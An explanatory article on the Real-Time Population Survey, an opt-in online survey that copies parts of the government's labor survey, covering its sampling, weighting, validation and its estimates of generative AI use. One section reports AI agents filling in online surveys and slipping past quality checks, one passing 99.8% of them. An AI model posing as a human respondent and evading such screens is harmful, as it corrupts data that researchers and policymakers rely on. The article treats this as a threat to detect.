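# The Real-Time Population Survey as a measure of generative AI use

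## Why two economists built their own version of the government's labor survey

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin started it in spring 2020 to find out how many people the COVID-19 pandemic had put out of work. Since August 2024, Bick, Blandin and David Deming, an economist at Harvard, have used it to ask about 5,000 people every quarter whether and how they use generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

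The RPS partly copies a much larger government survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), which is the source of the official unemployment rate. The Census Bureau runs the CPS every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its interviewers visit or telephone a sample of about 60,000 households, and one member of each household usually answers for everyone aged 15 and over. A household stays in the sample for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more.

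The core questions about work refer to the reference week, the calendar week containing the 12th of the month. Anyone who did paid work that week counts as employed. Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that a person without a job counts as unemployed only if they looked for work in the past month. People on temporary layoff are an exception and count as unemployed even if they didn't look. The BLS publishes the results about three weeks later.

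In spring 2020 the government's monthly labor survey was too slow. Its March figures covered the week from the 8th to the 14th. Bick and Blandin (2020) pointed out in *Real-Time Labor Market Estimates during the COVID-19 Outbreak* that new claims for unemployment insurance rose from 281,000 that week to 3.3 million the next, so the March figures missed nearly all of the labor market's collapse. The April figures, for the 12th to the 18th, were not due until 8 May, and the May figures were not due until 5 June.

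### The first estimates and the first test

Bick was then at Arizona State University and Blandin at Virginia Commonwealth University. Blandin recalled in VCU News' *How a VCU economist's project provided essential data early in the pandemic* that only a few weeks passed between the idea and the first numbers. The first wave (one round of the survey) had 1,100 respondents and covered 29 March to 4 April. It put the employment rate of working-age adults at 60.7%, against 72.7% in the official figures for mid-March, which implied 24 million fewer people at work. The unemployment rate had risen from 4.5% to 20.2%.

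The next wave, with 2,000 respondents, covered the same week as the official April figures, so it served as a public forecast that could be checked against them. On 24 April, Bick and Blandin published an estimated employment rate of 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.9% to 57.8% (*Real-time labour market estimates during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak*, VoxEU, 2020). Two weeks later, the BLS reported a rate of 62.7%. The official rate had fallen by ten percentage points, while the RPS estimate had implied a fall of about seventeen.

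Some of the gap was the government's error. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020), in *Real-time survey to provide timelier labor market data in era of COVID-19*, noted that CPS interviewers had, by the BLS's estimate, wrongly recorded more than 7 million people as employed but absent. Counting those people as not employed lowers the official rate to 59.0%. The RPS estimate, by then revised to 54.9%, was still four points lower. The survey matched the CPS much better for February, which respondents were also asked about. Their answers about employment, hours and earnings gave distributions "strikingly similar" to the February CPS, according to VCU News' *New survey shows decline in employment has slowed since mid-April* (2020). Blandin called this "a good outcome as a first test". That seems generous for the April estimate, since even the corrected official rate lay outside the interval he and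 Bick had published.

### What copying the CPS involves

A few months later, they found part of the reason in their own questionnaire. The episode, which Bick and Blandin (2022) describe in *Employer Reallocation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, best shows why they copy the CPS so closely.

CPS interviewers begin the section on work by asking, "Last week, did you do any work for pay or profit?" They ask whether the person had a job only if the answer is no. Bick and Blandin originally asked about having a job first, because that order read more naturally on a screen, and they counted anyone who said no as not employed. Someone who had done a few hours of paid work but didn't think of it as "a job" would therefore count as employed in the CPS but not in the RPS. Over the first seven waves, the unweighted RPS employment rate averaged ten percentage points below the official one. In July 2020,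 they ran two versions of the survey side by side that differed only in the order of these questions. The employment rate was 57.7% with the original RPS order and 61.9% with the CPS order, a difference that accounted for two fifths of the gap. They used the CPS order from then on.

The Real-Time Population Survey mirrors the CPS by using the same wording where practical. It also keeps the whole sequence of more than a dozen questions, many of which depend on earlier answers, that sorts people into five groups: at work, employed but absent, on layoff, searching for work, and outside the labor force. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that respondents in the current waves answer within a two-week window that overlaps the CPS reference week.

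Bick and Blandin call copying part of the Current Population Survey (CPS) a "scaffolding" approach. Because the CPS and the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) define "employed" the same way, the definition can't explain a difference between their results. Bick and Blandin also use the CPS as a large benchmark for weighting the RPS sample, and to check answers that the weights don't adjust. Since they copy only part of the CPS, they have time to ask respondents questions that no government interviewer asks.

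Copying the CPS has drawbacks. Its questions take up survey time that could go to new ones, and Bick and Blandin have to keep wording meant for an interviewer to read aloud. Some questions can't be copied exactly. CPS respondents describe their job search in their own words and someone codes the answers later, whereas RPS respondents tick items on a list, which may prompt more of them to report a search. Even with the right question order, RPS respondents were more likely than CPS respondents to have lost work since February 2020, and weighting on demographics left the employment rate 5.7 percentage points too low on average. Bick and Blandin then added the previous month's CPS shares of people at work and on layoff to the weights, which cut the average gap to 0.5 points. This improved the estimates, but matching the CPS on a figure used in the weights is no longer much of a test of the survey.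 In the AI waves, the weights include current employment and occupation from the CPS, so agreement on those two is guaranteed.

### The part they could not copy

The CPS is a probability sample, which means that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Census Bureau achieves this by drawing addresses at random. The RPS draws on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys for payment. The survey company Qualtrics assembles this panel of about 15 million people from several partner firms. Bick and Blandin say the panel is not a random sample even of Americans with internet access.

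With a probability sample, statistical theory gives the likely size of the sampling error, and the main worry is people who refuse to take part. That worry has grown for the CPS, whose response rate has declined over the past decade. With an opt-in panel, nobody knows a given person's chance of being included, so using the panel to describe the country requires assuming that its members resemble other people of the same age, education, income and so on in whatever the survey is measuring. Researchers can check this assumption for hours worked but usually not for a new question, and the 2026 paper concedes that the sample could differ from the population in unobserved ways related to AI use. For example, people who take paid surveys online might well be quicker than others to try a chatbot.

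The main reason for accepting this is cost. In 2022, a ten-minute survey of 1,500 people cost $7,500 through Qualtrics, compared with $39,500 on the Understanding America Study, a probability-based online panel at the University of Southern California, and $42,000 on a similar panel at the research organization RAND.

### How close the copy came

Bick and Blandin make the case for the method in a paper that became known, from its subtitle, as the "do-it-yourself CPS" paper. It first appeared in 2020 as a Dallas Fed working paper, *The Labor Market Impact of a Pandemic*, which claimed that researchers could supplement the CPS "for a few thousand dollars". The journal version, Bick and Blandin (2023), was published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* as *Employer Reallocation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. It argues that researchers can trust a new survey on questions no other survey asks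 if its results are accurate on questions whose answers are already known. The figures below come from the 2022 version.

| Measure | RPS | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in February 2020 | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Usual weekly hours, February 2020 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| Hours worked last week, June 2021 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| Weekly earnings, February 2020 (geometric mean) | $792 | $793 |
| Ten years or more with employer, before the pandemic | 28.7% | 26.7% |
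| Paid by the hour, February 2020 | 65.0% | 57.5% |
| Working in "other services", February 2020 | 12.7% | 4.9% |

Most of the RPS estimates are close to those in the CPS, with a few exceptions. The RPS has more workers in "other services", probably because some people did not know which industry to pick from a list. Its surplus of hourly workers is harder to explain and persisted throughout the pandemic waves. Its unemployment rate was also higher, by an average of 1.6 percentage points from May 2020. Some of that gap may come from error in the CPS. People report more unemployment in their first CPS interview than in later ones, perhaps because they learn that some answers lead to extra questions. Bick and Blandin calculate that this pattern could account for 39% of the difference.

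They also compared the RPS with other online surveys on the share of adults employed and at work. The RPS differed from the CPS by 1.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 for the Census Bureau's own Household Pulse Survey and 4.3 for the Understanding America Study. That is a striking result for a cheap opt-in sample, but the RPS weights already included the previous month's CPS share of people at work. The results for hours, earnings and tenure are therefore better evidence of the survey's accuracy.

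### A question the CPS could not answer

The paper's main finding concerns people who changed employer. By March 2021 most of the lost employment had come back, but official data could not show whether people had returned to their old jobs or found new ones. The CPS stops interviewing each household for eight months out of sixteen, and its job tenure supplement runs only every other January.

Bick and Blandin asked employed respondents which month they had started working for their current employer, with "February 2020 or earlier" as the first option. Among people who had a job in February 2020, 62.8% were with the same employer in March 2021, 11.0% were not working, and 26.2% had a new employer. In CPS data for 1997 to 2019, the share with a new employer after a year never exceeded 13.1%. Of people with at most two years in their job, 60.7% had left or lost it, compared with 16.2% of those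 with ten years or more.

The economists could check part of this against the CPS, which shows that 88.8% of people employed in February 2020 also had a job in February 2021; the RPS figure was 89.7%. The 26.2% figure had no official counterpart. The comparison with earlier decades also uses RPS data for one year and CPS data for all the others, so some of the apparent doubling could come from the change of survey. The AI questions have a similar limitation. The RPS's labor market figures can be checked against the CPS but its AI figure can't, so the AI figure's credibility depends on how well the labor market figures match.

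### The turn to AI

The pandemic waves ran twice a month until September 2020 and then monthly until June 2021. Bick and Blandin kept the survey going with several waves a year, on subjects such as working from home and moves between states. In June 2024 they piloted questions on generative AI with 2,551 respondents. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 5,014 respondents received the full set of questions in August 2024 and 5,329 in November. They have repeated it every quarter since, and in August 2025 they added questions about specific work tasks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where Bick now works, publishes 137 of the resulting data series in its public database, according to the bank's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

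The two economists' universities and the Dallas Fed paid for the pandemic waves. The Walmart Foundation has helped fund the AI work from the start, and later supporters include the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth and the Russell Sage Foundation jointly gave $80,000 for three further waves. Qualtrics currently charges $5.50 per completed survey, or $27,500 for 5,000 responses, so the grant roughly covers its fees for those three waves.

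Equitable Growth made that grant because no government survey was collecting worker-level data on generative AI, according to its notice, *Tracking Generative AI Adoption at Work* (2025). The Census Bureau was asking businesses about AI, but not workers. By contrast, in 1984 the CPS had carried a supplement on who used a computer at work and at home, and Bick and colleagues modeled their own questions on it.

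The gap has since narrowed. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS), which it recruited from randomly selected addresses. It did not publish the results until April 2026, in *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), which describes HTOPS as experimental. The Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in the March 2026 round said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. But the questionnaire gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so the figure does not isolate generative AI.

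The CPS has been slower to add questions about generative AI. The draft of its November 2025 internet supplement, by the federal telecommunications agency NTIA (2025), included a question about digital assistants such as Alexa but none about generative AI. In spring 2026 nine senators urged the agencies to collect better data on AI and work, using the CPS among other surveys. That June the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposed three monthly CPS questions on generative AI at work. The BLS instead plans to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for a full day hour by hour. The questions would run for two years from January 2027, but in July 2026 the plan still needed clearance from the White House budget office, as FedScoop reported in *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of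 nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

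## How a wave is recruited, screened and weighted

Each wave begins with invitations to members of the Qualtrics panel. Mercer (2024), a Pew Research Center methodologist, writes in *Online Panel Sample Quality* that companies find people for opt-in panels through social media advertisements, mobile apps and customer loyalty lists, and he names Qualtrics among the examples. Qualtrics charges $5.50 for a completed survey, and the respondent gets 30% to 50% of that, or $1.65 to $2.75.

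Bick and colleagues give Qualtrics quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region, so that the sample does not just consist of the panel members who answer first. Once a group is full, Qualtrics turns away further people in it. The categories have to be broad (five age bands and three levels of education, for example) because the last places in narrower ones would take too long to fill. In the pandemic waves, Bick and Blandin found racial minorities and high-income households the hardest to recruit. When only about 5% of the sample was still to be filled, they often told Qualtrics to ignore some of the quotas.

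Panel members can't take two waves in a row. Bick and Blandin couldn't check whether anyone came back later, though Qualtrics staff told them very few did. A rise in AI use from one quarter to the next is therefore a difference between two groups of people, and the RPS can't show whether any particular person has started or stopped using AI.

### The screens

Qualtrics starts with a soft launch, a small trial release, to see how long the survey takes. It then drops anyone who finishes in less than half the median time. It also asks respondents to promise "thoughtful and honest answers" and drops those who refuse or say they can't promise either way. Qualtrics staff say this question works better than any other screen, although someone who only wants the payment has an incentive to promise.

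After the survey closes, Qualtrics staff review the responses and remove any that look suspicious. In the online appendix to the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues say this typically removes around 10%. Their February 2025 working paper gave 1% to 3% for the same waves. The appendix doesn't list the criteria for suspicious responses, so an outsider can't judge whether this step removes careless people or just unusual ones.

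In 2024 the economists also read what respondents had typed about their industry and removed answers that seemed to come from a bot, fewer than ten per wave. They lost a few hundred more people in each full wave, mostly because an occupation was missing or because someone was absent from work and had not answered the question about AI use in the past week. About 97% of the collected responses remained.

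### Answers written by AI

These screens work best against careless people and simple scripts. A language model can write a plausible sentence about an industry, and software can slow the responses to a human pace. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review from a research organization at the University of Chicago, cites a test by the political scientist Sean Westwood, whose AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard quality checks. Finding fewer than ten bots in a wave is therefore weak evidence that few AI-generated responses got through.

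Researchers disagree about how common such responses are. Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms to look for AI agents, which are programs that complete surveys on their own (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, 2026). They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses resembled older scripted bots. However, the panel company Prolific employs Gordon, paid for the study and built the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

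Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher figures. Depending on the platform, 6% to 41% of participants failed its detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, writes that the panel company CloudResearch has now caught fully autonomous agents attempting its surveys, after earlier finding none. CloudResearch sells protection against such agents, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer.

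Real people also use chatbots to help them answer. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing and pasting. The share who appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The problem is worst where people have to write a lot, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), so it should be less of a concern for the RPS, where respondents mostly tick boxes. Someone who does paste an RPS question into a chatbot is using generative AI, and would be correct to report that they use it.

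Fully fake responses could distort the estimate more, depending on how many there are. Suppose that 40% of real respondents use generative AI. If 1% of all responses were fake and every one of them claimed to use it, the estimate would be 40.6%. With 10% fake responses, it would be 46%. Fake responses that mostly said "no" would lower the estimate.

Careless human respondents may well be a bigger problem than AI agents. Gordon and colleagues found that the quality of human answers varied far more between platforms than AI agents could explain, and was worst on marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. Qualtrics also pools respondents from partner panels. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer found in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) that people recruited through Prolific and CloudResearch passed attention checks more often than those recruited through Qualtrics.

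Pew Research Center has found that bogus respondents in opt-in samples disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups. The RPS has too few respondents aged 18 to 24, so the weights make each of them count for more, including any bogus ones. An unusually high rate of AI use among the youngest respondents therefore deserves more caution than the same rate among people in their forties.

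### The sample before weighting

The quotas bring the sample fairly close to the population, but clear differences remain. The table compares the unweighted RPS with the CPS for the two full waves of 2024, which had 10,241 usable responses, and for the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, which had 19,030. The later figures come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick and colleagues. All figures are shares of adults aged 18 to 64, so the unemployed share is lower than the unemployment rate, which is a share of only those working or looking for work.

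| Share of adults aged 18 to 64 | CPS 2024 | RPS 2024 | CPS 2025–26 | RPS 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 15.0% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Aged 35–54 | 42.3% | 45.0% | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| Aged 55–64 | 20.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 17.2% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 12.9% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| High school or less | 37.1% | 32.9% | 36.3% | 31.1% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 37.1% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
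| Household income up to $50,000 | 26.1% | 31.4% | 23.8% | 32.0% |
| Unemployed | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Outside the labor force | 22.6% | 19.3% | 22.4% | 15.5% |

The RPS overrepresents people with degrees and people with low household incomes. Those two groups overlap little in the population, so the panel seems to attract people who are educated but short of money. The RPS also has more than twice the CPS share of unemployed people, who have time to take surveys and a use for the payment.

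Most of the gaps between the sample and the CPS were wider in 2025–26 than in 2024. The surplus of people aged 35 to 54 grew from 2.7 to 7.4 percentage points, and the shortage of people outside the labor force roughly doubled. The shares of 18- to 24-year-olds and of unemployed people moved slightly closer to the CPS. Bick and colleagues describe the population shares as similar, which is fair for most rows of the table, but the weights have more to correct than in 2024.

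### Raking, step by step

Bick and colleagues correct these differences by raking, a method that W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published in 1940. Each respondent starts with a weight of one. Raking then adjusts for one characteristic at a time, raising the weights of people in underrepresented groups and lowering the weights of people in overrepresented ones.

In an invented sample of 100 people, 60 have a degree. Half of the degree holders use AI and a quarter of the others do, which makes 30 plus 10 users, or 40%. But only 40% of the population has a degree. To match that, each degree holder gets a weight of 40/60, or 0.67, and everyone else gets 60/40, or 1.5. The weighted estimate of AI use is 40% of 50% plus 60% of 25%, or 35%, which is five percentage points lower than the unweighted estimate.

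Now suppose that half the population is under 40, and that the sample contains 40 younger and 20 older people with degrees, and 10 younger and 30 older people without. After weighting for education, younger people have only 41.7% of the total weight. Raising their share to 50% also raises the share of degree holders from 40% to 43.4%, because most of the younger people have degrees. The computer then adjusts for education again, which lowers the younger share to 48.6%. It keeps alternating between age and education, and the errors shrink with each round until both shares are right. Because AI use in this example depends only on education, the final estimate is still 35%.

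The RPS weights its sample to match the CPS on 48 statistics at once, with a total of 295 categories. For example, sex is one statistic with two categories, and sex combined with education is another with twelve, because the weights distinguish six levels of education, compared with three in the quotas. The weights also match the shares of people who are employed, at work and in the labor force, overall and within demographic groups, and the shares of workers in 22 broad occupations, some of which the economists merge because too few respondents work in them. The 2024 waves have one further adjustment, for people who had not heard of generative AI, which the next section explains.

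After weighting, the RPS matches the CPS almost exactly on every characteristic in the list. The weighting makes a real difference to the AI figures because AI use varies a lot with education and occupation. In 2025–26, the average weight was less than 0.5 for unemployed respondents and almost 1.5 for those outside the labor force.

### What the weights cannot repair

The weights can't correct the estimate if degree holders on the panel use AI more than degree holders elsewhere. Suppose that 40% of degree holders and 20% of other people in the invented population use AI, while the rates on the panel are still 50% and 25%. The true rate is 28%, but the raked estimate is still 35%, because raking corrects the share of degree holders in the sample but not the higher rates of AI use among panel members.

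People who take surveys online may well be more interested in technology, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge, but the survey could also understate AI use in some groups. A lawyer who uses AI all day is unlikely to take a ten-minute survey for two dollars, so the high earners on the panel might be the ones with less demanding jobs and less use for AI.

The choice of panel can greatly affect measured AI use. EMI, a company that sells survey samples, reports that ChatGPT use ranged from 26% in one commercial panel to 55% in another. EMI has a reason to publicize such differences because its business is blending panels, and differences in age or education might explain part of this gap. Still, Qualtrics spreads the survey across several partners' panels, so if the mix of partners changed between two quarters, measured AI use could change even if actual use stayed the same.

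Opt-in samples also tend to be less accurate than probability-based panels. In 2023, Pew Research Center compared online samples with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for probability-based panels.

AAPOR, the main professional association of American pollsters, advises that "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided" for volunteer online panels (quoted in Langer 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*). Bick and colleagues nevertheless call the RPS nationally representative, which is accurate for the characteristics used in the weighting but is an assumption for AI use.

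### Which checks are real tests

Weighting makes the RPS occupation shares match the CPS automatically. Because there were no quotas for occupation, the unweighted shares can be used to test how closely the sample resembled the CPS before weighting. Their correlation with the CPS shares (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) was 0.88 in 2024, when the RPS had too many managers, and 0.85 in 2025–26.

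Industry, earnings and college major are better tests, since neither the quotas nor the weights include them. For industry, the unweighted correlation with the CPS was 0.89 in 2024 and 0.86 in 2025–26. It was only 0.74 in the June 2024 pilot, because too many people picked "other services", as they had during the pandemic. To fix this, Bick and colleagues began requiring anyone who picked that option to describe their employer in a text box and then choose from five industries that a government coding program suggests. This change took effect in August 2024.

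Even without weights, the distribution of weekly earnings in the RPS was close to that in the CPS in 2024. The two were still similar in 2025–26, but the better-paid RPS respondents earned somewhat more than their CPS counterparts. This may affect estimates of AI use, because higher-paid workers use AI more.

The sample's mix of college majors gives the most reason for concern. Its unweighted correlation with the mix in the 2022 American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, fell from 0.83 in 2024 to 0.73 in 2025–26. The benchmark's age could explain part of the fall. But in both periods the most over-represented major was computers, mathematics and statistics, as one would expect if the panel attracted people who like technology. Weighting raises the later correlation to 0.85, so it corrects some of the mismatch.

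The correlation can also be high when individual industry shares are several points off, because industries differ so much in size. Health care, for example, employs far more people than mining in any plausible sample. More importantly, a sample could have the right number of accountants, at the right salaries, and still include too many who use ChatGPT.

### The authors' reply on hidden selection

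Bick and colleagues answer this worry by comparing AI use itself with other surveys. In December 2024 they put some of their questions into the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly online survey that uses a different company, IncQuery, to reach Americans aged 20 to 64. They applied their own weighting method to 4,698 responses and found that 40.7% used generative AI, compared with 39.6% in the RPS for August and November. For use at work, the figures were 27.1% and 26.5%. The published version, which includes the adjustment for awareness, shows 34.1% using ChatGPT in the SWAA and 32.3% in the RPS.

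Because the questions and the weighting were nearly the same, this comparison isolates the effect of changing the panel. EMI's panels differed so much that close agreement was not guaranteed, and it makes it unlikely that the RPS result is specific to Qualtrics. It is much weaker evidence about how people who join online panels differ from people who don't. The unweighted SWAA also had too many unemployed people (9.7%, against 2.8% in the CPS) and too few outside the labor force (14.3%, against 21.5%), so the two panels seem to attract similar people. If those people use AI more than others do, both surveys would overestimate AI use and still agree.

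A comparison with a survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism has the same weakness. In April 2024 the institute found that 18% of American adults used ChatGPT at least weekly, while 19% of RPS respondents later that year had used it in the previous week. YouGov, which ran the institute's survey, also recruits its panel online. The institute's survey took place several months earlier and included people over 64, who use ChatGPT less, so the close match is weaker evidence for the RPS estimate than it seems.

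Of the three surveys, only Pew's addresses the worry directly. It drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of its respondents aged 18 to 64 said they had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues compared this with 29% in the RPS for August and November 2024. Their later adjustment for awareness raised the RPS figure for ChatGPT to 32.3%, widening the gap to about five points.

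The surveys also differed in timing and wording. The RPS waves came six to nine months after Pew's survey, and growth in ChatGPT use in between could account for the whole gap. But Pew counted everyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, whereas the RPS asked about products only if people said they used generative AI. Pew's wording should therefore give a higher figure, which could hide some overstatement in the RPS. The comparison makes it unlikely that the RPS overstated ChatGPT use by half in 2024, but an error of several percentage points is possible. It also doesn't show that the 2025–26 waves were accurate, as their unweighted samples were further from the CPS in most respects.

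## How the survey asks about AI use, and how the wording changed the results

The AI part of the survey opens with a one-line definition of generative AI (it creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts) and three examples: ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. Bick and colleagues added the product names because they thought some people would know them better than the term. Employed respondents then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and to the same question about use outside their job. People without a job get only "Do you use Generative AI?" Anyone who says yes to any of these questions counts as a user, and the share of users is the adoption rate.

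Neither question mentions a period of time, so respondents decide whether a tool they tried months ago still counts. They also decide what counts as generative AI. Someone who only reads the AI summary above a page of search results, or accepts sentences that an email program suggests, may well say no. The survey lists specific products, including AI built into other software, such as Microsoft Copilot, but only people who have already said yes see the list. If few people say yes without having used generative AI, the survey's adoption rate is a lower bound on actual use.

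### The comparison with the personal computer

The loose wording is deliberate. The 1984 CPS supplement on computers asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", and asked everyone the same question about use at home. The CPS repeated these questions in 1989, 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2003, and dropped "directly" in the last two rounds. Bick and colleagues copied the later version, but changed "at home" to "outside your job" because people use chatbots on their phones wherever they are. The CPS also asked about internet use four times between 2001 and 2009, but did not separate use at work from use elsewhere.

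Because the questions were nearly identical, Bick and colleagues could compare adoption of the technologies by years since each one's first mass-market product. They date the personal computer (PC) from the IBM PC of August 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT, 26.5% used generative AI for theirs, according to the figures available at the time. Bick and colleagues concluded in February 2025 that workers had taken up generative AI "as fast as" the PC. The gap was much wider outside work, at 34% for generative AI and 5% for PCs. The internet had reached about 20% of the population in its second year and 60% in its seventh.

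The early users of generative AI were also similar to those of computers, except in the balance of men and women. About 40% of workers with a degree and about 20% of those without one used generative AI in 2024, almost the same shares as used computers in 1984. Men were more likely than women to use generative AI at work (29.1% against 23.5%), but women had been more likely to use computers (29.6% against 21.6%), largely because so many worked as secretaries.

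The choice of starting year matters a lot. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look much slower. Bick and colleagues say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The 1984 figures come from interviews in which one person often answered for the whole household, and that person might not know whether a spouse used a computer at work. PCs were expensive, while anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free, so, as Bick and colleagues note, equal adoption rates don't imply equal benefits.

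### An easy way out of the questions

Until August 2025, the survey asked whether people had heard of generative AI before. This awareness question came between the definition and the questions about use, and those who said no skipped the rest of the AI questions. This gave anyone in a hurry an obvious way to finish sooner.

In the August 2025 wave, Bick and colleagues tested the effect of question order by randomly assigning respondents to two groups. The first group got the old order, while the second went straight to the question about use. People in the second group who said no were then asked why, and one possible answer was that they had never heard of generative AI. In the first group, 79.6% counted as having heard of it, compared with 88.4% in the second. If each group had about 2,500 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two percentage points, so question order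 almost certainly caused the difference.

Among people who had heard of generative AI, about the same share used it in both groups. The awareness question had therefore screened out users and non-users at about the same rate, which made the adoption rate too low. If 60% of people who have heard of generative AI use it, for example, the old question order would give an adoption rate of 47.8% (60% of 79.6%), and the new order 53.0%.

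Bick and colleagues suspect that some respondents guessed that a "no" would spare them further questions, which is plausible for people who earn about two dollars per survey. If so, the new order weakens the incentive to say no but doesn't remove it. People who say they use AI still get follow-up questions about products, days, minutes and tasks, so some users may still say no to avoid them.

The economists then corrected the earlier waves. Using raking again, they raised the weight of users relative to non-users in the first group until its rates of use matched those in the second, with separate adjustments by sex, age, education and employment. They applied the same correction to everyone in the 2024 waves, since all had answered in the old order. This raised the overall adoption rate for August 2024 from 39.4% to 44.6%, and the rate for work from 28.0% to 33.3%.

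The revision to the work figure is larger than expected from the experiment. If only awareness had changed, both rates should have risen by a factor of 88.4/79.6, or 1.11. That would give 43.8% overall, close to the revised figure, but only 31.1% for work. Other changes in the weighting between versions of the paper may explain some of the difference.

The correction also assumes that the bias was the same size in 2024 as in August 2025. The evidence is that 79.4% of respondents said they had heard of generative AI in August 2024, almost exactly the share in the first group a year later, and Bick and colleagues report no trend in between. However, their February 2025 working paper gave 74.5% for August and November 2024 combined. If both figures used the same method, awareness must have fallen to about 70% in November. The figures may differ because only one is weighted.

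Even a flat awareness rate would be slightly odd, because the revised adoption rate rose by ten points over the same year and one would expect awareness to rise too. Perhaps fewer people were truly unaware of the technology, while more panel members had learned that answering "no" shortens the survey. If so, the bias was smaller in 2024 than in 2025, the correction for 2024 is too large, and AI use has grown faster since then than the revised series shows.

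The correction changed the paper's conclusion about the PC. In the abstract of the published version, Bick and colleagues write that work adoption of generative AI "has been faster than the personal computer". The new conclusion uses the same 2024 interviews with different weights. It is probably fairer, because the CPS asked the question about use first. Still, it is not very secure, because it depends on a seven-point gap between two surveys forty years apart, and the result moved by five points when the economists changed the order of two questions. The finding about use outside work is much more secure.

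### Nine waves, and how much of the movement is noise

The St. Louis Fed publishes the revised results in three series by Bick, Blandin and Deming: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The figures for August 2026 come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the project's website. The first column is a share of all adults aged 18 to 64, the second a share of employed adults, and the third a share of all hours worked.

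| Wave | Use generative AI | Use it for work | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | not asked |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |
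| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 2.1% |

Use at work fell by 2.3 points between the first two waves, even though the technology was spreading quickly. Each wave questions different people, so some of the change is due to chance. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a share p among n people (the typical size of the sampling error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 3,238 workers in August and 3,697 in November, the standard errors are 0.83 and 0.76 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.1 points. The fall is therefore about two standard errors, which is about the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

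But the RPS is not a simple random sample. When some respondents count three times as much as others, the estimate depends more on fewer answers and its standard error is larger. If the weights raised the variance by half, for example, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the fall would be well within the range of chance. The standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the correction for awareness. With both sources of uncertainty, the fall is not good evidence of a real decline. The rise of 14 points from November 2024 to May 2026 is about ten times even a 1.4-point standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

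Use at work fell from 45.2% in May 2026 to 40.5% in the latest wave, in August. This is the largest change between consecutive waves in either direction, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it. With about 3,500 workers per wave, the simple standard error of the change is 1.2 points, so the drop is about four standard errors, and still more than three if the weights raise the variance by half. The drop doesn't look seasonal either, since use at work rose in August 2025.

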